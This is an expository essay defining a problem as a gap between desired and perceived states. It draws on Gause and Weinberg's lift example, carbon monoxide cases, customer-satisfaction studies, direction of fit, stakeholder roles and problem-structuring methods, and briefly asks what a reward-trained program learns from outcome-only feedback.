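# What a problem is: the gap between how things are and how someone wants them

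## The definition: a difference between things as desired and things as perceived

Psychologists, management theorists, designers and computer scientists all study how people solve problems, so each field has to decide what a problem is. The usual answer is that a problem is a gap between how things are and how someone wants them to be. This leaves open whether "how things are" means the facts or someone's impression of them. It also leaves open whose wants matter, since two people who share a building can want quite different things from it.

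### The lifts in Brontosaurus Tower

*Are Your Lights on?* (Gause and Weinberg, 1982), a short illustrated book about working out what a problem is before trying to solve it, opens with the example of Brontosaurus Tower, a new 73-storey office block in the financial district of Gotham City. Its tenants find the lifts hopelessly slow, and some threaten to move out. The offices are open nine to five on weekdays, and lift traffic is spread fairly evenly across the floors because the occupants are. The landlord, Mr Diplodocus, still has floors to let and has spent heavily on advertising them. Nearly everyone who uses the building works in finance, a community small enough for complaints to spread quickly.

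At this point a reader starts proposing remedies, such as faster lifts, new shafts or staggered working hours. The book lists nine such ideas and points out that they all assume the problem belongs to the people riding the lifts. Mr Diplodocus has a different problem, because he wants to be rid of the complaints. With him as the client, the list of remedies changes completely and includes burning down the tower for the insurance money.

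*Are your lights on?* (2020), a set of notes that a reader of the book put online under its title, adds more parties and describes what each one wants. The tenants want to spend less time waiting. The landlord wants the complaints to stop or, failing that, not to hear them. The mail boy wants to finish his rounds with as little time, effort and aggravation as he can, and when he fails he resorts to rumours about labour law and unions, which prompts management to act. The landlord has a problem only after his wife speaks sharply to him, although the lifts were just as slow and the tenants just as cross the day before.

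Gause and Weinberg therefore ask who has a problem, and what its essence is for each of those people, before they consider any solution. For the same reason, they define a problem as "a difference between things as desired and things as perceived."

The desires and perceptions in this definition are a person's, so the speed of the lifts is not itself part of it. An inspector could measure the average wait on all 73 floors and still not know whether the tower has a problem, or how many it has, because that depends on how many people see something they do not want. "The lift problem" is a loose name for several problems involving the same lifts.

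Professional advisers have good reason to insist on this, since the person who hires them is often only one of the people affected. In *Formulating Problems for Systems Analysis*, a draft handbook chapter for analysts who advise governments and other large organisations, Checkland (1981) separates the role of bringing a problem from the role of working on it, though one person may fill both. He adds that the client, the decision maker and everyone else involved may each see the situation differently. The analyst's first job is to find out who thinks what has to change, and why, without taking sides.

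The *stakeholder* is the person whose desires and perceptions make a situation a problem, and the *solver* is the person or system that acts to remove the problem. Mr Diplodocus is the solver of the tenants' problem and the stakeholder in his own.

### The same gap in other fields

The idea of a gap is older than the book, and in psychology it goes back to the Gestalt school of the early twentieth century. Its members held that people grasp a situation as a whole, and that solving a problem means turning a disturbed pattern into a good one. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, call Karl Duncker's 1945 monograph probably the school's most important work on the subject. Duncker asked people how a doctor could treat an inoperable stomach tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak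 rays so that they meet at the tumour. He had people think aloud while they worked, and from what they said he drew trees that run from the task as given, through partial ideas, to particular proposals.

Öllinger and Goel describe problem solving as bridging the gap between an initial state and a desired state when the person knows no ready-made way across. By this definition, "3 × 4 = ?" is not a problem for most adults, who know the answer from memory, but it is one for a seven-year-old who is learning to multiply and has to apply rules. A two-year-old cannot even recognise that there is a question. So the psychologists' gap also depends on the person, but in this example it varies with what the person knows how to do and hardly at all with what the person wants. In Duncker's experiment, the experimenter supplies the desired state with the task, and the participants don't have the tumour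 themselves. The question of whose problem it is never comes up in the laboratory, which may be why psychologists had less to say about it than consultants did.

Management theorists had to consider what a problem is because managers have to find their own problems. Pounds (1969), in *The Process of Problem Finding*, asked how managers come to have the problems they work on, and tied the word "problem" to a difference between an existing situation and a desired one. Kilmann and Mitroff (1979), in *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, call a problem a discrepancy between what is and what could or should be. They add that people experience a problem only once the discrepancy passes a certain size. An organisation that loses 15 percent of its staff each year may consider this normal for its labour force and industry. At 40 percent, people start to think that something is wrong. Kilmann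 (1979), in *Problem Management*, applies the same idea to a museum and lists signs that alert an organisation to a gap, including rising costs, low morale, absenteeism and more complaints.

Design science is the branch of research that builds things to meet practical needs. In this field, *Explicate Problem* (Johannesson and Perjons, 2014) defines a problem as a gap between the current state and a desirable state. Their method starts by asking what problem the stakeholders of a practice experience and why it matters.

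The definitions that say "what is", "existing" or "current" refer to the facts, while Gause and Weinberg's refers to someone's perception of them. Kilmann calls it a Type 0 error when a problem exists and nobody senses it, and his example is a large government agency that claims to have no problems. Under Gause and Weinberg's definition nobody can make that error, because if no one perceives a shortfall, there is no difference between things as desired and things as perceived. There is only a state of affairs that somebody would mind if they knew about it. Conversely, someone who sees a shortfall that isn't there has a problem according to Gause and Weinberg, but is only mistaken according to a definition that starts from the facts.

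Both wordings are useful. Someone inspecting a hospital or a bridge needs the definition based on how things are, because it covers trouble nobody has noticed. The perceived version helps explain why people write letters, threaten to leave or hire a consultant, since people act on what they believe. It is safest to keep both and name them separately. The *actual state* is how things are, whether or not anyone notices, and the *perceived state* is how the stakeholder believes them to be.

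The desired side of the gap is also unclear. A state can be desirable without anyone desiring it. People are used to 15 percent turnover at the museum, but that doesn't mean they want it. Kilmann mentions expected performance and organisational goals close together, but what people predict can differ from what they want, so the two also need separate names.

### Notation

A few symbols make it easier to keep these things apart.

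Let *w* be the actual state of the world. A stakeholder never sees all of *w*, only a perceived state *p* = *o*(*w*). Here *o*, for observation, stands for everything that shapes the person's picture of the facts, including eyesight, memory, boredom, office gossip, and an assistant who decides which letters to pass on. Let *d* be the desired state, described in the same terms as *p* so that we can compare them.

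The gap *g*(*p*, *d*) is zero when *p* satisfies *d*, and it grows as *p* falls further short. "Satisfies" is looser than "equals" on purpose. A tenant who would put up with a minute's wait has no quarrel with thirty seconds. Finally, there is a threshold *θ*, below which the stakeholder ignores the gap. The stakeholder has a problem when

*g*(*p*, *d*) > *θ*.

Everything here except *w* varies from person to person. Two people can stand in the same lobby, in the same world, and differ in what they observe, what they want and how much they will tolerate.

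The *feedback signal* *f* is whatever reaches the solver as evidence of success or failure, such as a complaint, a rating or a passed test. It is different from the gap *g*, which no solver can observe directly. A tenant's letter of complaint arrives only if the gap passes the tenant's threshold, the tenant bothers to write, and somebody delivers the letter. Any of those steps can fail while the gap stays the same.

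Here is the notation with the lift case filled in. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | A tenant | The landlord |
|---|---|---|
| *w*, actual state | lifts take four minutes to arrive; tenants send thirty letters of complaint a week | the same |
| *p*, perceived state | a wait of about six minutes | thirty letters a week |
| *d*, desired state | a wait of one minute at most | no letters |
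| *g*, gap | five minutes | thirty letters |
| *θ*, threshold | two minutes | five letters |
| solver | the landlord | whoever the landlord hires |
| *f*, feedback signal | the letters that reach the landlord | the landlord's word on whether the letters have stopped |

The tenant overestimates the wait by two minutes, as people with nothing to do in a lobby tend to. This error widens the gap but does not create it. If the tenant judged the four minutes correctly, the gap would be three minutes, still above the threshold. The two columns cannot be added together to give a total amount of problem in the tower, because five minutes and thirty letters have no common unit.

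Waiting time appears in the landlord's column only in the row for the world, which he shares with everyone. His perceived state consists of letters, which are the feedback signal from the tenants' problem. As long as the letters track the waiting, the two problems grow and shrink together, and a landlord who looks only at his post will do roughly what the tenants want. But anything that stops the letters closes the landlord's gap, whether or not it closes the tenants' gap.

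The scene with his wife fits too, though the notes don't make clear how. She may have brought the complaints to his attention, which changes *p*, or he may have already known about them and she made him less willing to live with them, which lowers *θ*. Either way, he acquired a problem without any change in the lifts.

### Reward, and feedback on outcomes alone

The solver can be a program. Many current AI systems are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers. In training by reward, the system tries something, a scoring procedure turns the result into a single number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system's numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely and whatever led to a low score less likely. This cycle repeats many times. The score can come from a person's rating, a pass-or-fail software test or a count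 of letters. In each case it is a feedback signal, an *f* in the notation above, with no explanation attached. Feedback is *outcome-only* when it depends only on whether the problem appears to be gone, so it carries no information about why the situation was a problem or how the solver removed it. Suppose a program runs Brontosaurus Tower, where it schedules the lifts and handles the tenants' post, and it earns a reward of 1 for any week with five letters or fewer and 0 for any other week. The reward carries no information about the tenants, how long they waited or why they minded waiting.

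A program trained like this is in Mr Diplodocus's position, except that he has some idea of what it is like to stand in a lobby. He could work out from the letters that the people who wrote them see one thing and want another. It is harder to say whether the program needs to do the same. A *person model* is a representation of what a stakeholder perceives and wants, which a system keeps separate from its representation of the world. Can a system without one have any notion of a problem beyond a number that ought to be higher? And what is lost if a system only ever learns whether the problem went away?

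## How things are: fact, perception and expectation

Carbon monoxide is a good test of the definition because people can't see or smell it. A boiler that burns its fuel badly gives off the gas, and the early symptoms of poisoning, headache and nausea, are easy to mistake for flu. Suppose a woman rents a flat with a gas boiler and an alarm on the wall, and wants air that is safe to breathe. The actual state is what the air contains, and the perceived state is what she believes it contains. Either state may or may not match what she wants, so there are four cases.

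### Four cases in one flat

| | She believes the air is safe | She believes the air is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The air is safe** | *No problem.* The boiler burns cleanly, the alarm is silent and she sleeps. | *Phantom problem.* The alarm chirps because its battery is low. She takes this for a gas warning and spends the night at a neighbour's. |
| **The air is dangerous** | *Unnoticed problem.* The boiler leaks, the alarm's battery is dead, and she puts her headache down to flu. | *Ordinary problem.* The boiler leaks, the alarm sounds, and she goes outside and calls an engineer. |

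A *phantom problem* is a gap that exists only because the stakeholder misperceives the actual state. An *unnoticed problem* is an actual state that the stakeholder would want changed but doesn't perceive. The gap measured from the perceived state, *g*(*p*, *d*), is large in the right-hand column, and the gap measured from the actual state, *g*(*w*, *d*), is large in the bottom row.

The table classifies one feature of the world at a time. The woman in the unnoticed case notices her headache, so she has an ordinary problem with her head and an unnoticed one with her air. She will treat the headache, probably by going to bed early, which keeps her in the flat with the leaking boiler. The ordinary case also includes people who are right that something is wrong but mistaken about how much, like the tenant in Brontosaurus Tower who thinks a four-minute wait lasts six.

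### Why phantom problems are real problems

"Phantom problems are real problems" is a maxim in Gause and Weinberg's book. It follows from their definition, since the woman at her neighbour's perceives poisoned air and wants safe air. She loses a night's sleep and may pay for an emergency call-out. But she needs a new battery and an explanation, whereas someone with a leak might need a new boiler.

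The reader's notes *Are your lights on?* illustrate the maxim with a person who feels cold, looks at the thermostat, finds that the room is quite warm, and no longer has a problem. The problem was a phantom if the person wanted the room at 21 degrees and was misjudging it by feel, but someone who wanted to feel warm is still shivering and has learned nothing useful. The notes treat illness as the wrong conclusion, one that sends people to bed with medicine they don't need, but shivering in a warm room can also be a sign of fever. A solver has to know which state someone wants to change before dismissing their problem as a phantom.

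Gause and Weinberg's definition also implies that the woman has no problem while she sleeps through the leak, and gets one when the alarm goes off. This is odd, because it means that a working alarm causes problems and that taking out its battery prevents them.

Gause and Weinberg don't consistently hold that a problem exists only once somebody perceives it. Later in the book they say that the trickiest part of certain problems is recognising that they exist, which makes little sense on that view. They also use the word "misfit" for a solution that clashes with the people who have to live with it. They say that some misfits are dangerous and that most are easy to solve once recognised, so a misfit is a problem even before anyone notices it.

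### Which state to measure from

On the perceived-state reading, a person can never be wrong about having a problem. Yet if the woman wakes up in hospital and hears that the boiler had leaked for a week, she will surely say that she had a problem all week and didn't know. The reading also makes it hard to see why she bought an alarm to warn her of gaps she would otherwise miss. A defender can reply that she already perceived a risk, and that the risk was her problem. That reply works for cautious people, but not for a tenant who is breathing carbon monoxide and has never heard of it.

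The actual-state reading works for the leak but has trouble with the false alarm, where the air in the flat is fine and the woman is still awake on a neighbour's sofa. Here too, one can reply that her fear is part of the actual state of the world and she doesn't want to be afraid, so her fear is an ordinary problem. This reply is good and points to the right remedy. But if asked what the problem is, she will say "gas", and anyone trying to predict whether she will phone an engineer or a friend needs that answer.

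The actual-state reading also implies that people have problems where few would look for them. Suppose a woman likes a colleague who privately finds her dull but never shows it. She would mind a great deal if she knew. On this reading, she has a problem for as long as they work together, even if she never finds out.

One compromise is to measure the gap from what the stakeholder would perceive if informed. If *p*\* is that perception, she has a problem when *g*(*p*\*, *d*) > *θ*. By this test, the leak is a problem but the false alarm is not. The test still depends on the stakeholder, because a concentration in parts per million only matters once someone has put it in terms she cares about.

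The difficulty is deciding how much she must know to count as "informed". If she would know every relevant fact, *p*\* is the relevant part of *w*, and the compromise becomes the actual-state reading again, including what it implies about the dull colleague. If she would know only some of the facts, someone has to choose which, and that choice can determine whether she has a problem. For example, she has one if she is told only that the alarm is making a noise, but not if she is also told about the battery.

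Imagining people as informed also changes the situation being assessed. The woman wants to know about any leak in her flat and doesn't, so her ignorance is something she would want changed. If she were informed, that gap would be closed, so the compromise cannot count it. The compromise also leaves out her fear, because an informed woman would not be frightened on her neighbour's sofa. Information may change what she wants too, but that is a question about desire.

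The compromise therefore doesn't replace either of the other two measures. It is most useful for prompting the solver to ask whether the person would still mind if they knew what the solver knows. The engineer who has checked the boiler can usually answer that question.

### Disappointed expectations

People also use "how things are" to mean a departure from how things usually are. The *expected state*, *e*, is how the stakeholder predicted things would be, and some accounts of problems start from it.

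The best-known account of problems as failed expectations is the philosopher Karl Popper's. In a 1972 radio talk, published in *All Life is Problem Solving* (1999), he held that a problem arises for an animal when one of its expectations, innate or learnt, proves wrong. The animal then tries different movements, drops the ones that fail and, if it survives, ends up with a new expectation. Popper found the same three stages (problem, attempted solutions, elimination of the failures) in an amoeba's movements, in the evolution of species and in science.

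He also argued that problems come before observations. Someone told only to "observe" will ask what to observe, and needs a question that looking could answer. The function *o* in *p* = *o*(*w*) depends partly on what people are looking for. In the example of the unnoticed leak, a tenant who suspects nothing has no reason to inspect the boiler's flame.

Popper's account leaves out desire, which does little harm in science. A physicist whose prediction fails has a problem even if the result is welcome, and a better theory solves it by supplying a better expectation. But the tenants of Brontosaurus Tower wouldn't get upstairs any faster if they learned to expect a four-minute wait. Popper himself goes beyond expectation when he discusses evolution. He says a change in the environment creates a problem for a species if the species must adapt or die out. Since a species doesn't predict anything,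 the standard in this case is survival rather than expectation.

Some definitions mix the two standards. The Open University's free online course *Systems engineering* defines a problem as "an unwelcome deviation from a standard or expected state of affairs". "Unwelcome" refers to desire and "expected" to prediction. A tenant whose flat has been damp since she moved in expects it to be damp, so the damp doesn't deviate from what she expects. Unless some other standard rules out damp, curing it would be what the course calls an opportunity, a chance to improve on the existing state of affairs, even though the tenant may consider the damp a problem.

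### What happens when people wait longer than they expected

Marketing researchers turned the comparison with expectations into a theory of customer satisfaction. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, proposed that satisfaction depends on what people expected and on how far their experience departed from it, a departure he called disconfirmation. A two-stage field study of a flu inoculation, covering people who had it and people who didn't, supported the model. If satisfaction *S* is a simple weighted sum, and *e* and *p* are scores on one scale, then

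*S* = *a* × *e* + *b* × (*p* − *e*) = *b* × *p* + (*a* − *b*) × *e*.

So for a given experience *p*, higher expectations reduce satisfaction only if *b* is larger than *a*. If *a* is larger, people who expected more are more satisfied with the same experience.

*The clock is ticking—Or is it?* (Caruelle, Lervik-Olsen and Gustafsson, 2023) tested the theory on people who were really waiting. The researchers first asked one group how long they would expect to wait for an agent in a fast-food chain's online chat. The average answer was 237 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of 145. Other participants then entered such a chat to ask the price of a children's meal, with a clock running beside the window. The agent, actually a chatbot, appeared after 92 seconds (one standard deviation early), 237 seconds (on time) or 382 seconds (one standard deviation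 late). The researchers excluded people who got the price wrong or did something else while they waited, which left 191 in the analysis.

On a scale from 0 to 100, satisfaction with the wait was 23.4 points higher after the short wait than after the expected one, and 10 points lower after the long one. Good surprises had more than twice the effect of bad ones. Of 200 store managers surveyed, 91 percent had believed the opposite.

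The result is weaker evidence about expectation than it seems, because the participants who waited longer than they expected also waited longer than the other participants. Anyone with other things to do would rather wait 92 seconds than 382, whatever they had predicted. A better test would make everyone wait four minutes, after leading some to expect two minutes and the rest to expect six.

The theory also implicitly relies on what people want. Subtracting the expected wait from the actual one gives a difference in seconds, but it doesn't establish that a shorter wait is better. Caruelle and colleagues count a short wait as a positive surprise because customers value timeliness.

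### Chronic pain and a windfall

A person can have a problem even when things are as good as he expected, or better. For example, a man with chronic back pain rates it 6 out of 10 every morning, and every evening he correctly predicts a 6 for the next day. He wants a 0, so his gap is six points even though his expectations are met. On a morning when the pain is only a 4, he is pleasantly surprised but still has a gap of four points.

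When a woman inherits money from an uncle she had never heard of, her prediction was badly wrong, but there is no gap between how things are and how she wants them. Popper could say that the inheritance leaves her with the puzzle of who this uncle was, but she won't want to undo it.

Consumer research has a milder version of the pain case. A diner who expects a bad meal and gets one has had the expectation confirmed but is unlikely to be satisfied, according to *Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry in TheorizeIt, an online catalogue of research theories. Researchers therefore proposed comparing performance with other standards, such as desires. In an experiment reported in *A desires congruency model of consumer satisfaction* (Spreng and Olshavsky, 1993), the match between performance and desires strongly predicted satisfaction, while disconfirmation of expectations had no significant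 effect.

A later study with camcorders found that expectation mattered more. In *A Reexamination of the Determinants of Consumer Satisfaction*, Spreng, MacKenzie and Olshavsky (1996) gave 207 people one of two sets of product information, designed to create different expectations, and then had them use the camcorder. The results supported their model, which included both expectation and desire and measured them separately. The two experiments differ on how much expectation matters, but both confirm that desire matters, and neither gives a reason to treat expectation and desire as the same thing.

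The older findings also call for caution because of how researchers often measure disconfirmation. They ask people whether a product was better or worse than they expected, and people who liked it tend to answer "better". *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019), a meta-analysis, found disconfirmation and satisfaction so closely related that measures of the two are hard to tell apart. A strong correlation between them may therefore arise largely because both measures ask the same question in different ways.

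### What expectation does explain

Whether people notice a gap depends a lot on what they expected. In another study, Caruelle and colleagues tested fifteen waiting times and found that satisfaction began to fall at an accelerating rate only when the wait was more than 238 percent longer than expected, or over thirteen minutes for someone expecting four. Below that point, people were mildly displeased and mostly let it go. Expectation therefore helps set the threshold *θ*, which is why an organisation used to losing 15 percent of its staff each year sees no need to discuss it.

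The source of an expectation also affects how much a gap lowers satisfaction, though the evidence here needs careful reading. Caruelle and colleagues asked 301 people to imagine a supermarket queue that took five minutes longer than they expected, five minutes less, or as long as they expected. When the expectation came from the person's own experience, satisfaction was 12 points lower after the longer wait than after the expected one. When it came from an estimate displayed in the shop, satisfaction was 28 points lower. Most of this difference arose because an accurate estimate made the people who waited as long as expected more satisfied, at 71 points against 57 for those relying on experience. The people who waited too long were about equally satisfied either way, at 42 points with the estimate and 45 without it.

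Finally, expectation affects what people perceive. Schiebler found that people's ratings drift towards what they expected, which corresponds to *a* being larger than *b* in the formula above, although people also tend to expect more of things that are in fact good. According to *Revealing the Actual Roles of Expectations in Consumer Satisfaction*, expectations play a major part in how people perceive the performance of credence goods, whose quality buyers find hard to judge even after using them. The air in a flat is similarly hard to judge. A tenant who moved in expecting clean air will go on perceiving it as clean, and if she has had a headache every winter since, she will have come to expect the headaches too.

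## How someone wants them: desires and the people who hold them

The tenant expects a headache every winter and wants not to have one. Her expectation was wrong if she doesn't get a headache this year, but getting one wouldn't make her desire wrong, and nobody would tell her to correct it.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the basket holds margarine instead. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. The detective fixes the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper fixes it by changing what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, an encyclopedia entry on *Intention*).

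Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, which cites Anscombe and the philosopher John Searle for the distinction, groups expecting with believing, and hoping and wishing with desiring. When *p* differs from *w*, *p* is wrong. When *p* falls short of *d*, neither need be wrong, and the person has a reason to change *w*. This is why measuring the lifts could not settle whether Brontosaurus Tower had a problem.

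Philosophers have found it hard to turn the illustration into a definition. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to last and moves the person to act. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer counterexamples. Fred is still sure it won't rain after he sees black clouds coming and admits that it looks like rain. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. Smith's test would count Fred's belief that it won't rain as a desire, and Sue's desire for her team to win as a belief. Smith could say instead that a belief disappears when the person comes to *believe* the contrary, but then he would be using belief to define belief.

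The objection shows that direction of fit may not explain what beliefs and desires are. A solver doesn't need that explanation and only has to know what the person wants changed. Sue's case still matters in practice because some desires give way when the facts go against them, so a solver can't assume that a desire will stay the same during the work.

### A faster report or an earlier decision

Suppose a woman who buys plants for a chain of garden centres asks its software supplier for a faster sales report. The report starts running at eight on Monday morning and takes two hours. She has her order ready by eleven and sends it to head office. The growers need the order by noon to deliver that week, but they keep getting it too late.

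Her *stated desire*, meaning what she says she wants, is a report that takes ten minutes. On this reading, the gap is an hour and fifty minutes, and a programmer can close it.

Her *revealed desire* is what her choices suggest she wants. The supplier's records show that she opens only the first page, which lists the twenty best-selling plants. Judging by that, she wants twenty figures early in the morning. The supplier could send her those at five past eight without speeding up the full report.

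Her *informed desire* is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Her order sits in a tray at head office until four, when the finance director signs the day's orders, but she assumes head office passes it straight on. A ten-minute report would only make the order sit there longer. If she knew this, she would ask the director to sign before noon, and the present report would be fast enough.

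All three readings can mislead. People fit their requests to the listener, so someone talking to a software supplier tends to ask for software. Choices depend on beliefs and available options as well as desires, so she may skip the later pages only because they load slowly. People who have long gone without something may also stop asking for it or trying to get it. An informed desire is someone else's estimate of what she would want, and a solver can easily mistake his own preferences for hers.

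In this example the facts change only what she wants as a means. She wants a faster report so that the decision comes earlier, and an earlier decision so that the plants are in the shops by the weekend. Her desire for a faster report depends on her false belief that the report is causing the delay. So although a desire isn't at fault for differing from the world, a desire for a means can rest on a mistake.

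Anscombe's work suggests a way to find the end. An agent reasons from ends to means, and Thompson notes that asking "Why?" brings out the same steps in reverse. Asked why she wants a faster report, the buyer might say that she wants to place the order sooner, and asked why again, that she wants to get this week's delivery. A few more questions would lead to profit or a happy life, but the software supplier can do little about either. A sensible place to stop is an end that the buyer recognises as hers and the supplier can still affect.

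Gause and Weinberg warn against mistaking a solution method for a problem definition, especially when the method is your own. "The report is too slow" already implies the remedy, though it sounds like a description of a problem. If the supplier writes it at the top of the project file, people will suggest better code and bigger computers, and no one will ask about the tray.

But some means can't be swapped for others. Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and as Sobel and Copp point out, awarding them the win would not satisfy her. If the buyer wants to choose the plants herself, a program that orders them automatically would not give her what she wants, even though it would get the plants to the shops sooner.

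The person may also have no settled end, so asking "Why?" may get different answers at different times. *La construction collective du problème dans la recherche-action* (Allard-Poesi and Perret, 2004) describes two and a half years of work with a French child-welfare association. On the telephone, its director general told the researchers that his staff lacked motivation, and he asked for a training course. When they met, he diagnosed a breakdown in strategy but still asked for training, largely because the association could get funding for that and not for consultancy. The researchers suggested that the managers draw up a strategic plan together. He objected that some of their proposals weren't practical enough and that others were a consultant's toolbox with no connection to the association. He admitted, with some satisfaction, that he was putting them in a double bind.

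### Whose desire counts

In the garden-centre case, the solver is the supplier, and the buyer is the *complainer*, the person whose complaint reaches the solver. The *client* is whoever engages the solver and can end the arrangement, perhaps a computing manager who never reads the report. The stakeholders include the buyer and the shop managers with empty shelves, who have never heard of the supplier. A complainer need not be a stakeholder, since people complain on behalf of others.

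Different people can hold these roles. In the child-welfare association, the director general was the client, and local government provided most of the annual budget of about €10 million. All 18 managers took part in the work. The association was meant to improve the lives of the roughly 155 children and teenagers its three centres took in, but the problem the director brought to the researchers was about his staff.

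Since each stakeholder has a separate problem, choosing whose gap to close requires some further principle, such as who pays, who suffers most or who has a right to decide. Kilmann and Mitroff recommend involving the people who experience the problem, those with relevant expertise, those whose commitment the remedy needs and those it will affect, arguing that this makes problem solving more effective. Effectiveness is a good reason to consult a finance director who could block the change, but a weaker reason to consult a child who could not, so the case for asking the child has to rest on fairness.

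Leaving people out can make a problem look simpler than it is. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, gives the example of rising water in Florida's canals. An analyst could write an equation relating the height of the water to the number of spillways and the level in the holding pools. But residents disagree about how far the sea is rising, whether to pay for spillways and how clean drinking water has to be. The equation leaves out these disagreements, and solving it would not settle them.

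### Solving the wrong problem

Statisticians call a false positive a Type I error and a false negative a Type II error. Later writers added a *Type III error*, which Kilmann and Mitroff define as "the probability of solving the wrong problem". They also say that no statistic can identify the right definition of a problem and that people can only estimate this probability subjectively.

Their explanation of how the error arises is more useful. They divide a consultant's work into five steps: sensing a problem, defining it, deriving solutions, carrying one out and evaluating the result. Clients often call a consultant in at the third step, with the problem already defined, or at the fourth, with the solution already chosen. The later the consultant arrives, the more people have committed to the existing definition and the harder it is to reopen. Consultants also bring their own bias, since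 a specialist in group dynamics tends to find poor relationships where an industrial engineer finds an inefficient flow of materials.

The fifth step could reveal the mistake, but Kilmann and Mitroff cite an estimate that fewer than 10 percent of organisational development programmes included any evaluation. Even an evaluation may be inconclusive, because if people are still unhappy, the consultant may have solved the wrong problem or a new one may have appeared.

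It is also unclear what makes a problem the wrong one to solve. In Dunn's version of the lift story, engineers propose more or faster lifts, at a cost the manager can't justify. Mirrors in the lobbies then stop the complaints. Dunn concludes that the mirrors solved the right problem and that everyone else had committed a Type III error, solving the wrong problem. But he also holds that problems don't exist apart from the people who sense them. The two claims are compatible only if a problem is right or wrong *for someone*. The manager wanted the complaints to stop, and they did, but a tenant who is late for a meeting might say that the manager had solved somebody else's problem.

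### Getting several versions before solving any

People can agree on the words for what they want and still want different things. *What's the Problem?* (Henriksen, 2022) describes a company that kept delivering late, although its managers all agreed that delivering on time was very important. Interviews showed that "on time" meant the date promised to the customer for the sales department, when the goods were ready for production, and whatever date the computer gave for planning. An order could therefore be late for sales and on time for production. The company improved its production systems, but its departments also had to agree on what "on time" meant.

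*Problem structuring methods* are procedures for bringing out such differences early. They grew out of operational research, which applies mathematics to decisions such as how to schedule deliveries. Jonathan Rosenhead's 1996 introduction to the methods, *What's the Problem?* (also the title of Henriksen's article), explains that the field's traditional techniques give little help in deciding what the problem is. The newer methods record how each party sees the situation, in a form everyone can follow. The group may end up with a well-defined project for the traditional techniques, or just enough clarity to agree on what to do.

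The best known is Checkland's soft systems methodology. Participants write short descriptions of the same activity, each from a stated point of view. A salesperson in Henriksen's company might describe dispatch as a way to keep promises to customers, and a production manager as a way to clear finished goods. For each description, the participants name who benefits or suffers from the activity, who carries it out and who could stop it. They then work out what the activity would need to include if that description were right, and compare this with what actually happens.

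Kilmann and Mitroff prefer open argument. For a hotel with slow lifts, they would gather fifteen to twenty people, including engineers, psychologists, decorators and guests, and put each kind in its own group so that the groups define the problem differently. The groups debate, and then one or two members of each meet to choose or combine definitions. Kilmann and Mitroff think combining them is probably the hardest part, and they wouldn't use this method for a simple problem with minor consequences.

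Allard-Poesi and Perret doubt that a single definition of the problem is necessary. They expect differences in power and outlook to make consensus rare, and they think disagreement leads to more creative solutions. For them, it is enough if people's different definitions lead to the same action. This is easier to achieve, but it can cause trouble later, because people who agreed to a plan for different reasons may judge its results differently.

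### Three views of what a problem is

Some of this disagreement is about what kind of thing a problem is. Landry (1995), in *A Note on the Concept of 'Problem'*, contrasts three views, each based on a broad theory of knowledge, and observes that they often differ in their language and in the action they lead to. Such views are usually called objectivist, subjectivist and constructivist.

An objectivist treats the late deliveries as a fact about the company that a competent outsider can diagnose. A subjectivist looks for the problem in what each manager perceives and wants, so must ask them. A constructivist holds that people form the problem as they deal with the situation and with one another, so there may be no finished problem to discover before they do.

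Gause and Weinberg's definition is subjectivist. A definition that measures the gap from the actual state is only partly objectivist, because the desired state still belongs to a person. The constructivist view fits the French director best, because his desired state kept changing as he talked. It also gives the solver more influence, since a solver who helps a client work out what he wants can steer him towards whatever the solver sells.

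### A formal theory with stakeholders in it

Engineers have a practical reason to write all this down precisely, since they often go straight from a customer's goals to a list of requirements. SureshKumar and Kannan (2026), in *A Formal Theory on Problem Space as a Semantic World Model*, try to put a description of the problem between the two. They define a stakeholder as anyone or anything with an interest in the system under development, or affected by it, that has at least one goal. An outcome is a statement that is true or false in a given *operational context*, meaning a particular input from the environment and the interactions that are active under it. A *desired outcome* *Y* supports a goal *G* if, in every context *c*,

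*Y*(*c*) is true ⇒ *G*(*c*) is true.

Desired outcomes describe what should hold, and outcomes describe what does hold, so there is a gap when a desired outcome is false. A note to the definition adds that a desired outcome need not be sufficient for a goal, since a goal may require several of them. The note contradicts the formula but is more plausible.

The theory would have helped the plant buyer. In an imagined dialogue, a stakeholder wants to write down a requirement, and the engineer refuses until they have settled which outcome would count as success, in what context, and where the system ends. For the buyer, the outcome might be that her order reaches the growers by noon on Monday. If the system includes head office as well as the software, the tray is part of the model. The theory also includes a proof that a description good enough for one set of desired outcomes may not be good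 enough once someone adds another. If a newly consulted shop manager adds an outcome, the engineers may therefore have to revise their description.

The theory is much less helpful when stakeholders disagree. In its example of a traffic light, the city's traffic department wants fewer accidents and less congestion, while pedestrians want to cross safely. SureshKumar and Kannan give them a single desired outcome, safe traffic flow with the rules maintained. But a longer green light for cars may reduce congestion and keep pedestrians waiting, and the theory has no rule for choosing between the two groups' desires. It also treats outcomes as only true or false, so it can't express how large a gap is or how large a gap someone will tolerate.

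The model also doesn't represent what stakeholders perceive. An outcome is true or false depending on the model's inputs and interactions, and pedestrians are black boxes that receive a signal and then walk or wait. Suppose the light works perfectly, but an elderly man thinks the crossing is dangerous and walks half a mile to avoid it. The engineers would still find that traffic flows safely and the system meets its goals.

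## Gaps that are not problems, and problems without a gap

Gause and Weinberg's definition may be both too broad and too narrow. The elderly man who walks half a mile to avoid a safe crossing has a problem under this definition, and few people would disagree. But the definition also covers the wishes that most people have and never act on, and it would be strange to call every one of them a problem. It also seems to leave out the problems that mathematicians spend years on without objecting to anything in the world.

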